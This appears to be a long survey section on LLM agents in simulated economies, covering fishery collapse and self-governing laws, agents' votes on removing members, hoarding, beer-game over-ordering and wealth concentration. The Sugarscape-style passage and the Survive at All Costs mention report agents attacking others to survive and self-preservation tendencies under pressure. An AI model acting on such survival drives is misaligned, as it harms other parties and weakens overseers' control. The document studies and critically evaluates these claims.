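De Lara, Gajardo and Ramírez (2009), in *Viable harvest of monotone bioeconomic models*, treat this question mathematically for real fisheries. A manager might require that enough spawning fish remain and that boats catch a minimum amount every year. The viability kernel is the set of starting states from which some sequence of harvests meets all such requirements for ever. From any state outside the kernel, every sequence of harvests eventually breaks at least one requirement. The kernel is hard to compute in general, but a few lines of arithmetic are enough for a simulated lake with one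 stock and a simple growth rule.

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, varied feasibility on purpose in a game called GovSim-SelfGovern. The game keeps GovSim's five agents, twelve rounds and doubling lake, but each agent now needs 7 fish a round. An agent that catches less must make up the difference from its savings, and it leaves the game for good if it can't. The three fisheries differ only in capacity:

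| Fishery | Capacity | Final sustainable yield | Need of five agents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 throughout | 50 | 35 | 0.70 |
| Duress | Falls from 100 to 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 1.08 |
| Fatal | Falls from 100 to 56 | 28 | 35 | 1.25 |

In the fatal fishery, a yield of 28 fish a round feeds four agents. If the lake stayed at 56 fish for the whole game, the group could catch 28 in each of the first eleven rounds and all 56 in the last, or 364 in total. Over twelve rounds, five agents need 420 fish and four need 336. Losing one agent would therefore not mean the group had behaved badly, but losing two would. A reserve of 100 fish would make it possible to feed all five, because it would cover the shortfall of 7 fish a round for 14 rounds, longer than the game lasts.

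The game the agents played was easier to survive, because the lake started at 100 and the group could save fish from the early rounds. If the group always left just enough fish to refill the lake and saved everything it didn't eat, the outcome would depend on when the lake's capacity started to fall. If it fell after the first harvest, the five agents would end up 11 fish short in the last round. If it started to fall one round later, which better fits the run lengths Rehm reports, they would all survive with about 30 fish to spare. Near-perfect planners might therefore have kept everyone alive even in the fatal fishery.

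The duress fishery is also feasible, with a little slack. Rehm describes it as having none, since half of each round's capacity adds up to exactly 420 fish. The group can take slightly more than that because some of the fish it leaves while capacity is falling would not fit in the smaller lake.

Taking only what one needs is not enough to survive in either shrinking lake. In the standard fishery without laws, GPT-5.4 Mini's agents apparently took exactly 7 fish each, and all of them survived. In the fatal fishery, every run with this model ended in round seven, about when a group that keeps taking 35 fish a round would empty the lake. These agents took no more than they needed, but they failed to save while fish were plentiful and to cut back or shrink the group afterwards.

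### Laws written as code

In half of the main runs, Rehm's agents could also make laws. After each harvest they held a discussion and could propose rules as short Python programs. A law could cap catches, set penalties, move savings between agents and a common treasury, or remove a member, but it could not create fish. The software tested each proposal on a copy of the game, and if it was faulty, the agent that wrote it had up to two chances to repair it. The agents then voted. A law that won a majority ran automatically in every later round unless the agents repealed it.

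Rehm tested eight models, two from each of four families: Mistral (Large 3 and Small 4), Qwen 3.5 (122B and Flash), GPT-5.4 (Nano and Mini) and Claude (Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5). Each played every condition five times, making 40 runs per condition. The main measure, intact survival, is the share of runs that lasted twelve rounds without anyone starving. An agent that the others voted out does not count as starved, so a community can be "intact" with one member left. The average number of agents alive at the end is therefore worth reading beside it:

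| Condition | Intact survival | Agents alive at the end (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, no laws | 52.5% | 3.12 |
| Standard, laws | 75.0% | 3.98 |
| Duress, no laws | 5.0% | 0.53 |
| Duress, laws | 5.0% | 0.62 |
| Fatal, no laws | 0.0% | 0.45 |
| Fatal, laws | 2.5% | 0.45 |
| Fatal, laws and extended reasoning | 27.5% | 0.82 |
| Fatal, laws enacted by one agent | 15.0% | 0.47 |
| Fatal, laws and a treasury of 100 fish | 27.5% | 1.40 |

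Laws seemed to help in the standard fishery, but the improvement could be due to chance. The improvement is significant on its own (p = 0.035), but not after correction for Rehm's six comparisons (p = 0.211). In the duress and fatal fisheries, laws made almost no difference to intact survival.

Scarcity explains only a small part of the losses in the fatal fishery. The harvest could have supported four agents indefinitely, but on average fewer than one was alive at the end. Scarcity explains even less of the duress result, where all five agents could have survived and 95% of runs still failed.

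Two changes each raised intact survival in the fatal fishery to 27.5%, or 11 of 40 runs, but the groups survived in different ways, which this measure does not show. With extended reasoning, in which the model works through a problem at length before it answers, all 11 successes came from shrinking the group. In the 15 runs where anyone reached the end, an average of 2.2 agents were left, well below the four that the lake could feed. The other change was to start the game with 100 fish in the common treasury, which the agents could distribute only by passing a law. Ten of its 11 successes kept all five members alive, and the agents hardly ever proposed removing anyone.

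The treasury made it feasible to save everyone, but 29 of the 40 runs still failed. Qwen 3.5 Flash kept all five agents alive in every run, while five of the other seven models never did. With only five runs per model, the differences between models are rough, but failures with a full treasury are much easier to blame on the agents than failures without one.

### Why the agents rejected their own laws

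In the three ordinary fisheries, 16.9% of the 2,171 valid laws the agents proposed would have removed a member immediately. When laws are grouped by purpose, removal was the third most common type, after catch caps and welfare. Only 1.6% of the removal laws passed, compared with 35.4% of catch caps.

Self-interest explains part of this. Agents almost always wrote removal laws without names, using a rule such as "keep the longest-serving members". The test run then applied the rule, and the ballot listed the agents it would remove. In the fatal fishery, without extended reasoning, agents voted for their own removal laws 66.1% of the time when the ballot named only others, and 18.9% of the time when their own name was on it.

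The laws were also often harsher than necessary. Of the 118 laws in the fatal fishery that named someone for removal, 91 would have removed at least two agents, although a healthy lake could feed four. Agents named on the ballot voted for such laws 6% of the time, and those who would have stayed did so only 18% of the time. Some laws may have had to remove more agents because the group had already overfished, but rejecting a law that removes four members to save one is not obviously a mistake.

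Rehm tested what the voters were reacting to by replaying one law with small changes, which produced 2,382 usable ballots. The law removed any agent that couldn't meet its need once the stock fell to a certain level. When that level was above the current stock, the removal happened at once and the ballot named the agent, and 8.3% voted yes. When the level was 10 fish, which the stock had not yet reached, 54.7% voted yes. A matching law that protected the agent instead got 60.1% when it took effect at once and 63.0% when it was postponed. Two thirds of the voters on the postponed removal mentioned the removal in their stated reasons, so misunderstanding does not explain the result.

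A follow-up tested the effects of the name and the delay separately. Approval for an immediate removal was 9.3% with a name and 15.0% without one, compared with 33.0% and 55.0% for a postponed removal. Delay made the larger difference overall. The name mattered mainly when it was the voter's own. Adding the voter's name cut support for a postponed removal from 53.8% to 15.3%, while adding someone else's cut it only from 56.1% to 50.6%.

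Rehm concludes that the form of a choice matters more than the agents' ethical beliefs. The replay only partly supports this, because postponing a removal also changes what the law does. A law that takes effect only when the stock falls to 10 fish may never remove anyone. Agents who reject exile now but accept it as a last resort may therefore be consistent, but they may still be choosing badly, because 10 fish can feed only one agent and the law would act too late to save the group. In the actual games, all seven runs in the fatal fishery that first removed a member in the opening three rounds ended intact, compared with one of the six that waited until at least the seventh. The numbers are small, and groups that act early may be better run in other ways.

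Wording had an even larger effect in a separate set of ballots on removing one agent from the 56-fish lake. Agents accepted their own removal 34% of the time with no added note, 91% with a note about duty to the community, and 2.5% with a note about self-interest. Rehm treats the 91% figure as an upper bound because the duty note also endorsed removal and promised that sacrifice would be rewarded.

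### Language models in a Sugarscape-style world

In *GovSim-SelfGovern* the agents knew that they had to feed themselves to stay in the game. Masumori and Ikegami tested whether LLM agents try to survive without being asked to, so their prompt lists the rules and possible actions but gives no goal. Each energy source on their grid provides 50 units, enough for 25 moves.

GPT-4o-mini agents multiplied exponentially when they had plenty of energy and could not attack. The researchers then allowed sharing and attacks, limited the population to 60 and ran the simulation for 1,000 steps. GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally, while GPT-4.1-mini agents rarely shared and kept trying to reproduce. Only GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash agents attacked at all, so having to compete did not make every model aggressive.

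Two further tests put survival under direct pressure. One was the two-agent test, run with the ordinary prompt and with the one that presented the situation as a game. The other instructed an agent to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps, either along a safe route or through poison that the prompt described as deadly. The table gives the share of trials in which agents attacked, shared or followed the instruction:

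| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked ("game") | Shared ("game") | Obeyed, poison | Obeyed, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 0% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 33.3% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33.3% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 0% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 100% | 33.3% | 100% |
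| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 100% |

The paper's text describes Gemini-2.5-Flash the opposite way, as peaceful only under the ordinary prompt. In many trials without attacks, the two agents died while searching together for energy that did not exist. Moving uses twice as much energy as standing still, so the search shortened their lives.

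### A survival instinct or a cue in the prompt

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that the models absorbed "genuine survival instincts" from human writing. In their favour, no one told the agents to stay alive, and some said they attacked because they needed energy to survive. Agents behaved similarly in preliminary tests that replaced "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack".

However, the prompt contains many other cues. Under its rules, agents "die" without energy and can take another agent's energy by killing it. It also lists the agent's descendants and attackers, and includes a request for its "thoughts and feelings". A model trained on many stories about desperate people could continue this one in the same way without any lasting drive to survive.

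The models' behavior also varied too much to look like a general instinct. Five of the eight never attacked in the two-agent test. Gemini-2.5-Pro killed in half of its trials but always walked into the poison when instructed to. Claude-3.5-Haiku usually avoided the poison but gave away energy it needed to live. The researchers suggest that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude-Sonnet-4 never attacked.

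Avoiding the poison is ambiguous evidence, because a dead agent cannot collect treasure. The models that always obeyed advanced 6.7 steps on average in the poison test, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe route, possibly because the poison stopped them before they reached the treasure. If so, an agent could refuse simply because it expected the task to fail.

GPT-4o attacked less under the "game" prompt, which Masumori and Ikegami take as a sign that its aggression was a real response to danger. But a model that imitates what people write would also behave differently in a game than in a fight for life, so the result fits both explanations. A better test would keep the energy losses and gains the same, remove every reference to death and killing, and use far more trials.

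Other research partly supports both sides. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models on varying amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly. Adding text about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave more, and adding text about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. The experiment shows that training text can cause such behaviour, though it did not test survival in a simulated economy.

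*Survive at All Costs* (2026) offers some support for a more stable trait. In one of its scenarios, an AI agent faces dismissal if the company it works for keeps losing money. The researchers found that models may take risky actions under such pressure, and linked the behaviour to a "persona vector", a pattern inside the model associated with self-preservation. Such a tendency could still need a prompt to trigger it.

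*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that researchers should check whether a result survives small changes to the setup before using it to explain social behaviour. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) tested a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a simulated social network, and found that sensitivity to such changes varies by model and outcome. By the first paper's standard, Masumori and Ikegami have shown how eight models responded to one set of prompts, but not that the models share an instinct. Rehm's voting results also need this caution, but the lake's arithmetic does not depend on the prompt.

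## Hoarding: when agents hold more than they need

In Rehm's shrinking lakes, agents that caught only what they ate starved because they had saved nothing for the lean rounds. Agents can also fail in the opposite way, by holding resources they will never need but others could use.

An agent is hoarding when it keeps a larger safety reserve than some stated risk would justify and, by keeping it, leaves others without or reduces trade.

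A prudent saver doesn't meet the first condition. A rich agent may not meet the second, for example if it owns many boats but spends or lends the income from them. Over-harvesting differs from hoarding because it concerns what an agent takes, not what it keeps. An agent can empty a lake and eat every fish, or hoard fish that it bought from others. In the energy-reserve experiment of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, agents could charge a private battery from their own surplus, which is saving without over-harvesting.

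To apply the test, suppose that each round an agent needs one unit of food and has a 0.2 probability of finding none. The probability that the next four rounds are all empty is 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or 1 in 625. It is therefore prudent to hold a reserve for three rounds, but not for 300.

The length of the simulation matters too. Over 100 rounds, the chance of at least one run of four empty rounds is about 12%. If running out means death, the agent might sensibly keep enough for six rounds, which lowers the risk of running out to about 1 in 1,000 as long as it can refill the reserve between runs of empty rounds. But it could never use up a 300-round reserve in a 100-round simulation. Any rule against hoarding, such as the ban in the simulated society Emergence World, needs a threshold of this kind to separate hoards from reserves.

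Meeting both conditions does not show why an agent hoards. Sugarscape's richest agent holds enough sugar to last at least 37 steps while others starve, but the designer's rules give it no way to stop harvesting or to share.

### How idle money slows an economy

Hoarding money has an extra effect, because one agent's spending is another agent's income. Suppose that everyone spends 4% of whatever they receive, and the designer gives one agent a grant of 100. The agent spends 4, whoever receives the 4 spends 0.16, and so on, for a total of about 4.2 units of further spending. If everyone spends 50%, the chain is 50 + 25 + 12.5 + …, which adds up to 100. In general:

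further spending = grant × c / (1 − c)

Here c is the share of each receipt that agents spend (the marginal propensity to consume). The 100 units still exist in both cases, but other agents earn different amounts from them. The formula also assumes that every payment reaches someone who can spend it. If the money stays in a shop's account, no one earns anything further from it.

### Money in the Pokhara town

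Regmi and colleagues measured this spending share in the Pokhara town, which has 100 agents and 762 businesses. In nine of the 91 runs, they chose 20 agents at random and gave each 5,000 rupees after 24 simulated hours. They compared these agents with the other 80 in the same run, so differences in tourism or prices between runs could not distort the result.

The recipients still held 99.8% of the grant after 60 hours and 96.7% after 311 hours. They spent an average of 2,096 rupees after the grant, compared with 1,896 for the others. The extra 200 rupees is 4% of the grant and could be due to chance (p = 0.22). Human households typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall, according to the studies that Regmi and colleagues cite. If everyone who receives money spends 4% of it, a grant of 5,000 rupees leads to about 208 rupees of spending in total, compared with 5,000 rupees if they each spend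 50%.

Money from outside the town didn't circulate much either. The researchers varied the number of tourists and recorded the following over two simulated weeks:

| | 0.5 tourists an hour | 6 tourists an hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses that traded | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per trading business (rupees) | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
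| Wages (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Menu items with a changed price | 0.27% | 0.32% | – |

Businesses took in over a million rupees more, while the town's total wages rose by about 7,000, an increase that could be chance. Wages fell from 90% of revenue to 20%. The Gini coefficient stayed at 0.67 throughout and did not reflect this shift, probably because it covers the agents' wallets and bank accounts but not the businesses' takings.

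The agents' wealth ranks also seemed to change little. In two weeks, only 21% of agents moved to a different fifth of the wealth distribution, compared with the 80% expected if ranks were reshuffled at random. This is probably because the average agent earned only about 2,600 rupees in that time, roughly a tenth of what the median agent already owned. The share that moved rose to 45% after 12 weeks (four runs) and 46% after 26 weeks (one run).

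### Thrift, or nothing to buy

The agents' savings were large compared with their spending. Those without a grant spent about 146 rupees a day, while the median agent in an ordinary run held about 24,300 rupees, enough for more than five months of purchases. That appears to meet the first condition for hoarding, though nobody stated what risk the agents were saving for. Exchange was also slow, but Regmi and colleagues do not report that anyone went short because others saved.

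The agents may have had little reason to spend. The town's sticky menu prices are one possible cause, but Regmi and colleagues did not separate their effect from the agents' reluctance to change prices. Agents changed a price about 18 times per run, out of roughly 28,000 actions. Sticky prices help explain why meals did not get more expensive when more tourists came, but not why recipients kept their grants, since 5,000 rupees bought as much food afterwards as before.

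The agents' limited needs explain the unspent grants better. Food is the only purchase the paper names, and an agent that has eaten gains little from a second meal. The agents could already afford months of meals, and people with ample savings also tend to spend less of a windfall. The agents also had only thirteen days to spend a grant worth about five weeks of purchases.

The agents may also have kept money out of habit, without any wish to save. They kept inviting one another to talk although about 97% of the invitations failed, mainly because the designers had capped the number of conversations. They may have been just as slow to reconsider what they did with money. Business owners could also have left wages alone out of habit. Regmi and colleagues suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages, but did not test this.

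A baseline of scripted agents that, for example, buy a meal when hungry and nothing else would help separate these explanations. If they also kept 97% of a grant, the environment would be enough to explain the result. Adding rent, or tools that raise earnings, would show whether LLM agents spend when they have something worth buying. Until someone runs such tests, the idle money in the town is only weak evidence that the agents managed it badly.

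### Over-ordering in the beer game

Agents may also stockpile to avoid running short, which can cause a shortage in a supply chain. Researchers study this problem with the beer distribution game, which Jay Forrester of MIT invented in the late 1950s. Four players act as a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill orders from the player below them and order more from the player above. Deliveries take about two weeks, the players cannot talk, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. In the version Kim describes in *MIT's 'Beer Game' explains panic's impact*, storing a case costs 50 cents and failing to deliver one costs a dollar.

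The delay makes overreaction easy. Suppose a shop sells 4 cases a week, is 4 cases short and waits three weeks for deliveries. It orders 8 cases instead of 4, and because the shelf is still short, it orders 8 again in each of the next two weeks. By the time the first delivery arrives, the shop has ordered 12 extra cases to fill a gap of 4. It then orders nothing for two weeks to use up the surplus. Its supplier sees orders of 8, 8, 8, 0 and 0, although customers bought 4 cases every week. If the supplier reacts the same way, the swings grow further up the chain. This is called the bullwhip effect.

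People play this game badly, with costs averaging about ten times the optimum (Sterman, *What the Beer Game can teach us about hoarding toilet paper*). Sterman and Dogan (2015), in *I'm not hoarding, I'm just stocking up before the hoarders get here*, analysed a version that gave players no good reason to over-order. Customer demand was constant, every player knew this, and no player competed with another for the same supplier's goods. Even so, 22% of participants placed orders more than 25 times demand. *When Less Leads to More*, by Dogan and Sterman, gives demand as 4 cases a week, so each of these orders was for more than 100 cases.

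Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, gave all four roles to LLM agents. Weekly demand varied randomly between 0 and 8 cases, a range the agents knew. Each type of team played 32 games of 20 weeks. In teams made up of a single model, order variance, a measure of how widely orders swing, increased by 74% to 82% along the chain. When a scripted rule that follows recent demand placed the orders instead, there was no significant bullwhip effect (p = 0.37), so the game itself doesn't seem to make large swings inevitable.

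Sharing stock and backlog figures among the agents reduced the swings. The median order variance was:

| Team | No shared information | Shared information |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.7 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.3 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.1 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 11.9 |
| People (UTD) | 20.5 | 17.6 |
| People (UW–Madison) | 30.9 | 19.8 |

The medians for people and models are fairly close, but the averages are far apart. Without shared information, the average variance was 8,434 and 1,148 for the two groups of people, and between 29 and 58 for the models. A few people placed enormous orders, which the models rarely did. These LLM agents therefore reproduce ordinary overreaction much better than extreme panic.

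Jiang and colleagues found that the agents gave less weight to goods on order than to goods in stock, the same mistake as the shop in the example. They also describe the agents as self-interested, because a stronger model placed above the retailer lowered its own costs but raised those of the whole chain. This is weak evidence of selfishness, since the game rewarded each agent for minimising its own costs. The effect may also depend on the other models in the chain, since the same group reports in *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games* (2026) that adding a more capable model to a Llama-based chain improved overall performance.

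Agents can also over-order because they are instructed to. *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (2025) assigns some agents a "risk-averse" role, whose definition includes over-ordering to avoid running out.

### Over-ordering when the team shares a goal

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) ran a 25-week game 30 times with each model. GPT-5 mini had an average cost of 3,927 and a cost of 8,644 in its worst run. Llama 4 Maverick did about as badly, with 4,026 and 8,912. Qwen-3 4B averaged only 1,585, and its worst run cost 2,847. Selfish incentives are a poor explanation for these results, because the players shared the goal of keeping the whole chain's costs low.

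All three models played the same game, so GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick could have kept their costs much lower, as Qwen-3 4B did. Their costs were still reasonable by human standards. GPT-5 mini's costs were 33% lower than those of teams of Georgia Tech students, and Qwen-3 4B's were 77% lower.

When Long and colleagues limited each agent's orders to a fixed budget, costs fell by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 39% for GPT-4o mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but only 3% for Qwen-3 4B. They say the limit stops agents from "panic buying" after they run out of stock. That term may suggest too much about the agents' state of mind, since a limit would also curb oversized orders caused by bad arithmetic.

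Long and colleagues also checked whether the swings were just random variation in the model's answers. They asked Qwen-3 4B for each order 10 or 100 times and used the most common answer. Orders still varied widely between runs, especially at the distributor and the factory, although customer demand was identical each time. They conclude that the model lacks a stable rule for managing stock, and mention that it neglects goods already on the way.

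More information did not always help. Telling every agent the current customer demand cut costs for all four models, by 7% to 38%. Adding five weeks of past demand and an analysis of how it fluctuated cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%, but the more advanced models did worse with this extra information than with current demand alone.

### Warnings, drug shortages and bank runs

Warnings of a shortage often set off panic buying. *ShortageSim* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a drug market in which LLM agents play competing manufacturers, a group of hospitals that buys as one, and the American drug regulator. When some manufacturers lose capacity, the others must decide whether to expand. The regulator either announced shortages once they were confirmed or warned of possible ones in advance. With early warnings, the buyer's average stockpiling rose from 7.7% to 16.9%, while total supply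 hardly changed. Manufacturers didn't invest because they were unsure that the extra demand would last. The buyer had good reason to stock up because holding spare drugs cost less than running out.

Whether patients suffered is less clear. ShortageSim counts a shortage whenever orders exceed supply, and orders include units meant for the stockpile. If patients need 100 units, manufacturers make 100 and the buyer orders 117, ShortageSim records a shortage of 17 even though there is enough for every patient. Because the simulation has only one buyer, it also can't show some hospitals stocking up at the expense of others.

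In a separate set of cases based on real production stoppages, simulated shortages lasted 19.1% longer than the real ones when the regulator could not make announcements, compared with 4.5% longer when it did. Without a trusted signal, the buyer kept stockpiling after failed deliveries and manufacturers became more cautious about expanding. Cui and colleagues' results are therefore evidence against vague early warnings, but not against announcing a confirmed shortage.

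A bank run is a form of panic buying in which depositors rush to withdraw cash. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) used GPT-4.1 mini to play bank depositors in the American banking crisis of March 2023. By the paper's figures, Silicon Valley Bank owed depositors $173.1 billion and had $13.0 billion in liquid assets and $174.0 billion in long-term ones. If depositors wait, the bank can pay them all. If they all withdraw at once for fear of a loss, the bank must sell its long-term assets at 85% of their value, which leaves $160.9 billion, or 93 cents per dollar of deposits.

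In the simulation, 81.3% of uninsured depositors withdrew their money, compared with 34.5% of insured ones. An uninsured depositor who expects a run does better by withdrawing early. The insured withdrawals are harder to justify, since insurance removes that reason to hurry. Rajan and Ruaño scripted parts of the crisis to match the real events, including the rise in Silicon Valley Bank's perceived risk of default, so the agents did not start it by themselves.

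### When stockpiling prevents collapse and when it causes it

Whether a stockpile protects a group depends partly on where it comes from. In Rehm's standard fishery, the lake holds at most 100 fish, and the fish left after each round's catch double. The five agents need 35 fish a round. From a full lake, they can catch 50, eat 35 and store 15, and the 50 left will double to 100. If they caught only 35, the lake would still refill only to 100, so storing the extra 15 doesn't reduce the number of fish available in the next round.

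If the group tries to save faster by catching 60 fish a round, it empties a lake whose fish double each round in the third round. It then has 55 fish in store and nothing left to catch, while the more patient group has 45 in store and a full lake. The extra 10 fish would feed the first group for less than a third of a round.

A reserve helps most if agents build it before supply falls. Once a shortage has begun, any unit one agent stores may be one that another needs now. Sterman and Dogan note that a buyer competing for limited goods may still be right to stock up then, even though this makes the shortage worse. Their version of the beer game had no such competition, so participants who over-ordered harmed themselves too.

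A common reserve can be smaller than the total of several private ones. If five agents each have a 0.2 probability of an empty round, and their bad luck is independent, the probability that all five have one together is 0.00032. Those with food can usually help those without if the group has a way to share, which in GovSim-SelfGovern meant passing a law to distribute the treasury. If a drought hits all five at once, the common reserve must be as large as the five private ones combined.

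## How wealth concentrates, even by chance

A few agents can end up with nearly everything even if none of them hoards, cheats or plays badly. The yard-sale model, in which identical agents win or lose wealth on the toss of a fair coin, demonstrates this most clearly. It shows how much concentration the rules of exchange can produce even when agents make no decisions.

### A fair game that favours the rich

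Chakraborti proposed the model in 2002, and Hayes gave it its name the same year. At each step, the program picks two agents at random and sets a stake, which is a fraction f of the poorer agent's wealth. A fair coin decides which of the two pays the stake to the other. If the poorer agent has x and the richer one has y:

x → x + s × f × x

y → y − s × f × x

Here s is +1 if the poorer agent wins and −1 if it loses. Total wealth never changes. The stake represents a mistake about price. For example, an agent that pays 12 for something worth 10 has handed over 2 units of wealth.

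Suppose f is 20% and the two agents hold 100 and 300. They play for 20 units. If the poorer agent wins, it has 120 and the next stake is 24, so losing the next round leaves it with 96. If it loses first, it has 80 and the next stake is 16, so winning the next round brings it back to only 96. A win and a loss, in either order, therefore move 4 units from the poorer agent to the richer one.

The game is still fair in the sense that nobody gains or loses on average. After two tosses, the poorer agent has 144, 96, 96 or 64 units with equal probability. These average 100, but the agent is worse off in three of the four cases. An agent that is the poorer player in 100 tosses and wins exactly half of them keeps only 13 of its 100 units. The average stays at 100 because a few agents have long winning streaks.

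*The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange* (Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and Wang, 2016) explains that a rich agent can withstand more losses because it stakes a smaller fraction of its wealth. In the example, the agent with 100 units must win four tosses in a row to overtake the one with 300. If it loses four in a row instead, it has 41 units left and needs nine straight wins to get ahead. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) points out that the poorer agent can't make large profits when it trades with the rich, because the stakes shrink with its wealth.

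Giving the poorer agent slightly better odds may not be enough to help it. According to *Yard-Sale exchange on networks* (2012), one lucky agent may still end up with everything. Greenberg and Gao (2023), in *Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling*, report the probability of winning that the poorer agent needs to prevent this:

p* = ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln((1 + f)/(1 − f))

For a stake of 20%, p* is about 0.55. At that win rate, wins and losses roughly cancel out, since 11 wins and 9 losses turn 100 units into 99.7. If the poorer agent wins 52% of the time, it gains 0.8% of its wealth per toss on average, yet 52 wins and 48 losses turn 100 units into 29.

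### Why one agent ends up with everything

Boghosian, Johnson and Marcq (2014), in *An H theorem for Boltzmann's equation for the Yard-Sale Model*, proved that in a very large population the Gini coefficient never falls and eventually approaches 1. Börgers and Greengard (2023), in *A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model*, give a much shorter proof that, for any number of agents and without redistribution, one agent's share of the wealth approaches 100% with probability 1. Each agent's chance of being that agent equals its initial share of the wealth, so an agent that starts with 30% has a 30% chance.

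Their proof measures concentration by squaring each agent's share and adding the squares. The sum is 1 if one agent owns everything and 1/n if n agents own equal shares. For two agents with shares of 0.25 and 0.75, the sum is 0.625. If they toss a fair coin for a stake of 0.05, the sum becomes either 0.58 or 0.68, which averages 0.63. In general, a fair trade raises the expected sum by twice the square of the stake.

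The sum can never exceed 1, so the stakes must shrink towards zero. Each stake is a fraction of the poorer agent's wealth, and any two agents keep meeting. The stakes can therefore approach zero only if at least one agent in every pair is almost broke, so only one agent can be rich.

Börgers and Greengard also consider agents that differ in how much they are willing to stake. They find that each agent's chance of ending up with everything still equals its starting share of the wealth, so staking less slows the process down but does not improve those odds.

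The theorem describes an endless game, but most simulations are short. With stakes of 20%, an agent that is always the poorer player and wins half its tosses loses half its wealth after about 34 tosses. If each agent trades only a dozen times, chance will produce some inequality but nothing close to a single owner.

### How the exchange rule changes the result

A fair coin does not always lead to one owner. Greenberg and Gao compare several exchange rules, and small differences between them have large effects:

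| Stake | What happens to an agent with nothing | Long-run result with a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed amount | It stays and can win wealth back | Stable inequality |
| A fixed amount | The program removes it | One agent owns everything |
| A fraction of the loser's wealth | It never quite reaches zero | Stable inequality |
| A fraction of the poorer agent's wealth (yard sale) | It never quite reaches zero | One agent's share approaches 100% |

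When stakes are fixed and agents with nothing stay in the game, wealth settles into an exponential distribution. Its Gini coefficient is 0.5, and the richest tenth owns about a third of everything. This setup resembles the random gifts in *Wealth Distribution in a Transfer Economy*. If the designer removes bankrupt agents instead, one agent eventually owns everything, even with the same coin and stakes. Many agent economies remove an agent when its balance reaches zero, so their designers may be causing some of the concentration they observe.

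Basing the stake on the loser's wealth protects the poor but gives the rich a reason to refuse trades, which they don't have under the yard-sale rule. If two agents hold 100 and 300 units and the loser gives up 20% of their wealth, the richer agent risks 60 to win 20 and loses 20 on average. Hayes called this the theft-and-fraud model, because no rich agent would knowingly agree to the trade. Greenberg and Gao note that if agents could refuse, trading would stop as soon as wealth became unequal.

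### The advantage of the already wealthy

The yard-sale model uses a fair coin, but real economies often give the wealthy better terms. Polk and Boghosian (2020) mention in *The Nonuniversality of Wealth Distribution Tails Near Wealth Condensation Criticality* that rich borrowers pay lower mortgage rates than poor ones. An agent economy could do the same if, for example, agents with larger balances could buy more computing power and negotiate better deals.

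The simplest way to model an advantage for richer agents is to let the richer agent win more than half of its tosses, say 55%. Börgers and Greengard's proof still applies, so one agent still ends up with everything. But an agent's chance of being the winner no longer has to equal its starting share of the wealth.

Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition*, use an advantage that grows with the wealth gap between the two agents and disappears when they are equally rich. They set it against redistribution, which moves every agent a small part of the way towards the average wealth. If ζ is the strength of the advantage and τ the rate of redistribution, measured on the same scale, the richest agent's long-run share in a very large population is:

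share = 0 if ζ ≤ τ

share = 1 − τ/ζ if ζ > τ

The threshold is the point where advantage and redistribution are equal. Below it, some agents are richer than others, but no agent holds a noticeable fraction of the total. With redistribution at 0.2, an advantage of 0.25 gives one agent 20% of all wealth, an advantage of 0.4 gives it half, and an advantage of 0.8 gives it three quarters.

Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and Wang show where the formula comes from. If the richest agent holds a share c, that share changes at the rate:

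c × [ζ × (1 − c) − τ]

The agent can win only what others own, so its rate of gain falls as 1 − c shrinks. Redistribution takes the same proportion of its wealth throughout. With ζ at 0.4 and τ at 0.2, a share of 1% grows by 19.6% per unit of time and a share of 40% grows by 4%. Growth stops at 50%, where gains equal losses.

This threshold is sharp only when there are many agents. Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues ran simulations with 64, 128, 256 and 512 agents, and the results matched the formula more closely as the number increased. For an economy of five or ten agents, the formula is only a rough guide, but it does show that a small change in the designer's rules can decide whether one agent becomes dominant, even if the agents' behaviour stays the same.

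### Unequal returns

Wealth can also concentrate without any trading, because some agents earn more on what they own. If two agents each start with 100 units and reinvest everything, the one earning 2% a round has 269 units after 50 rounds, while the one earning 7% has 2,946.

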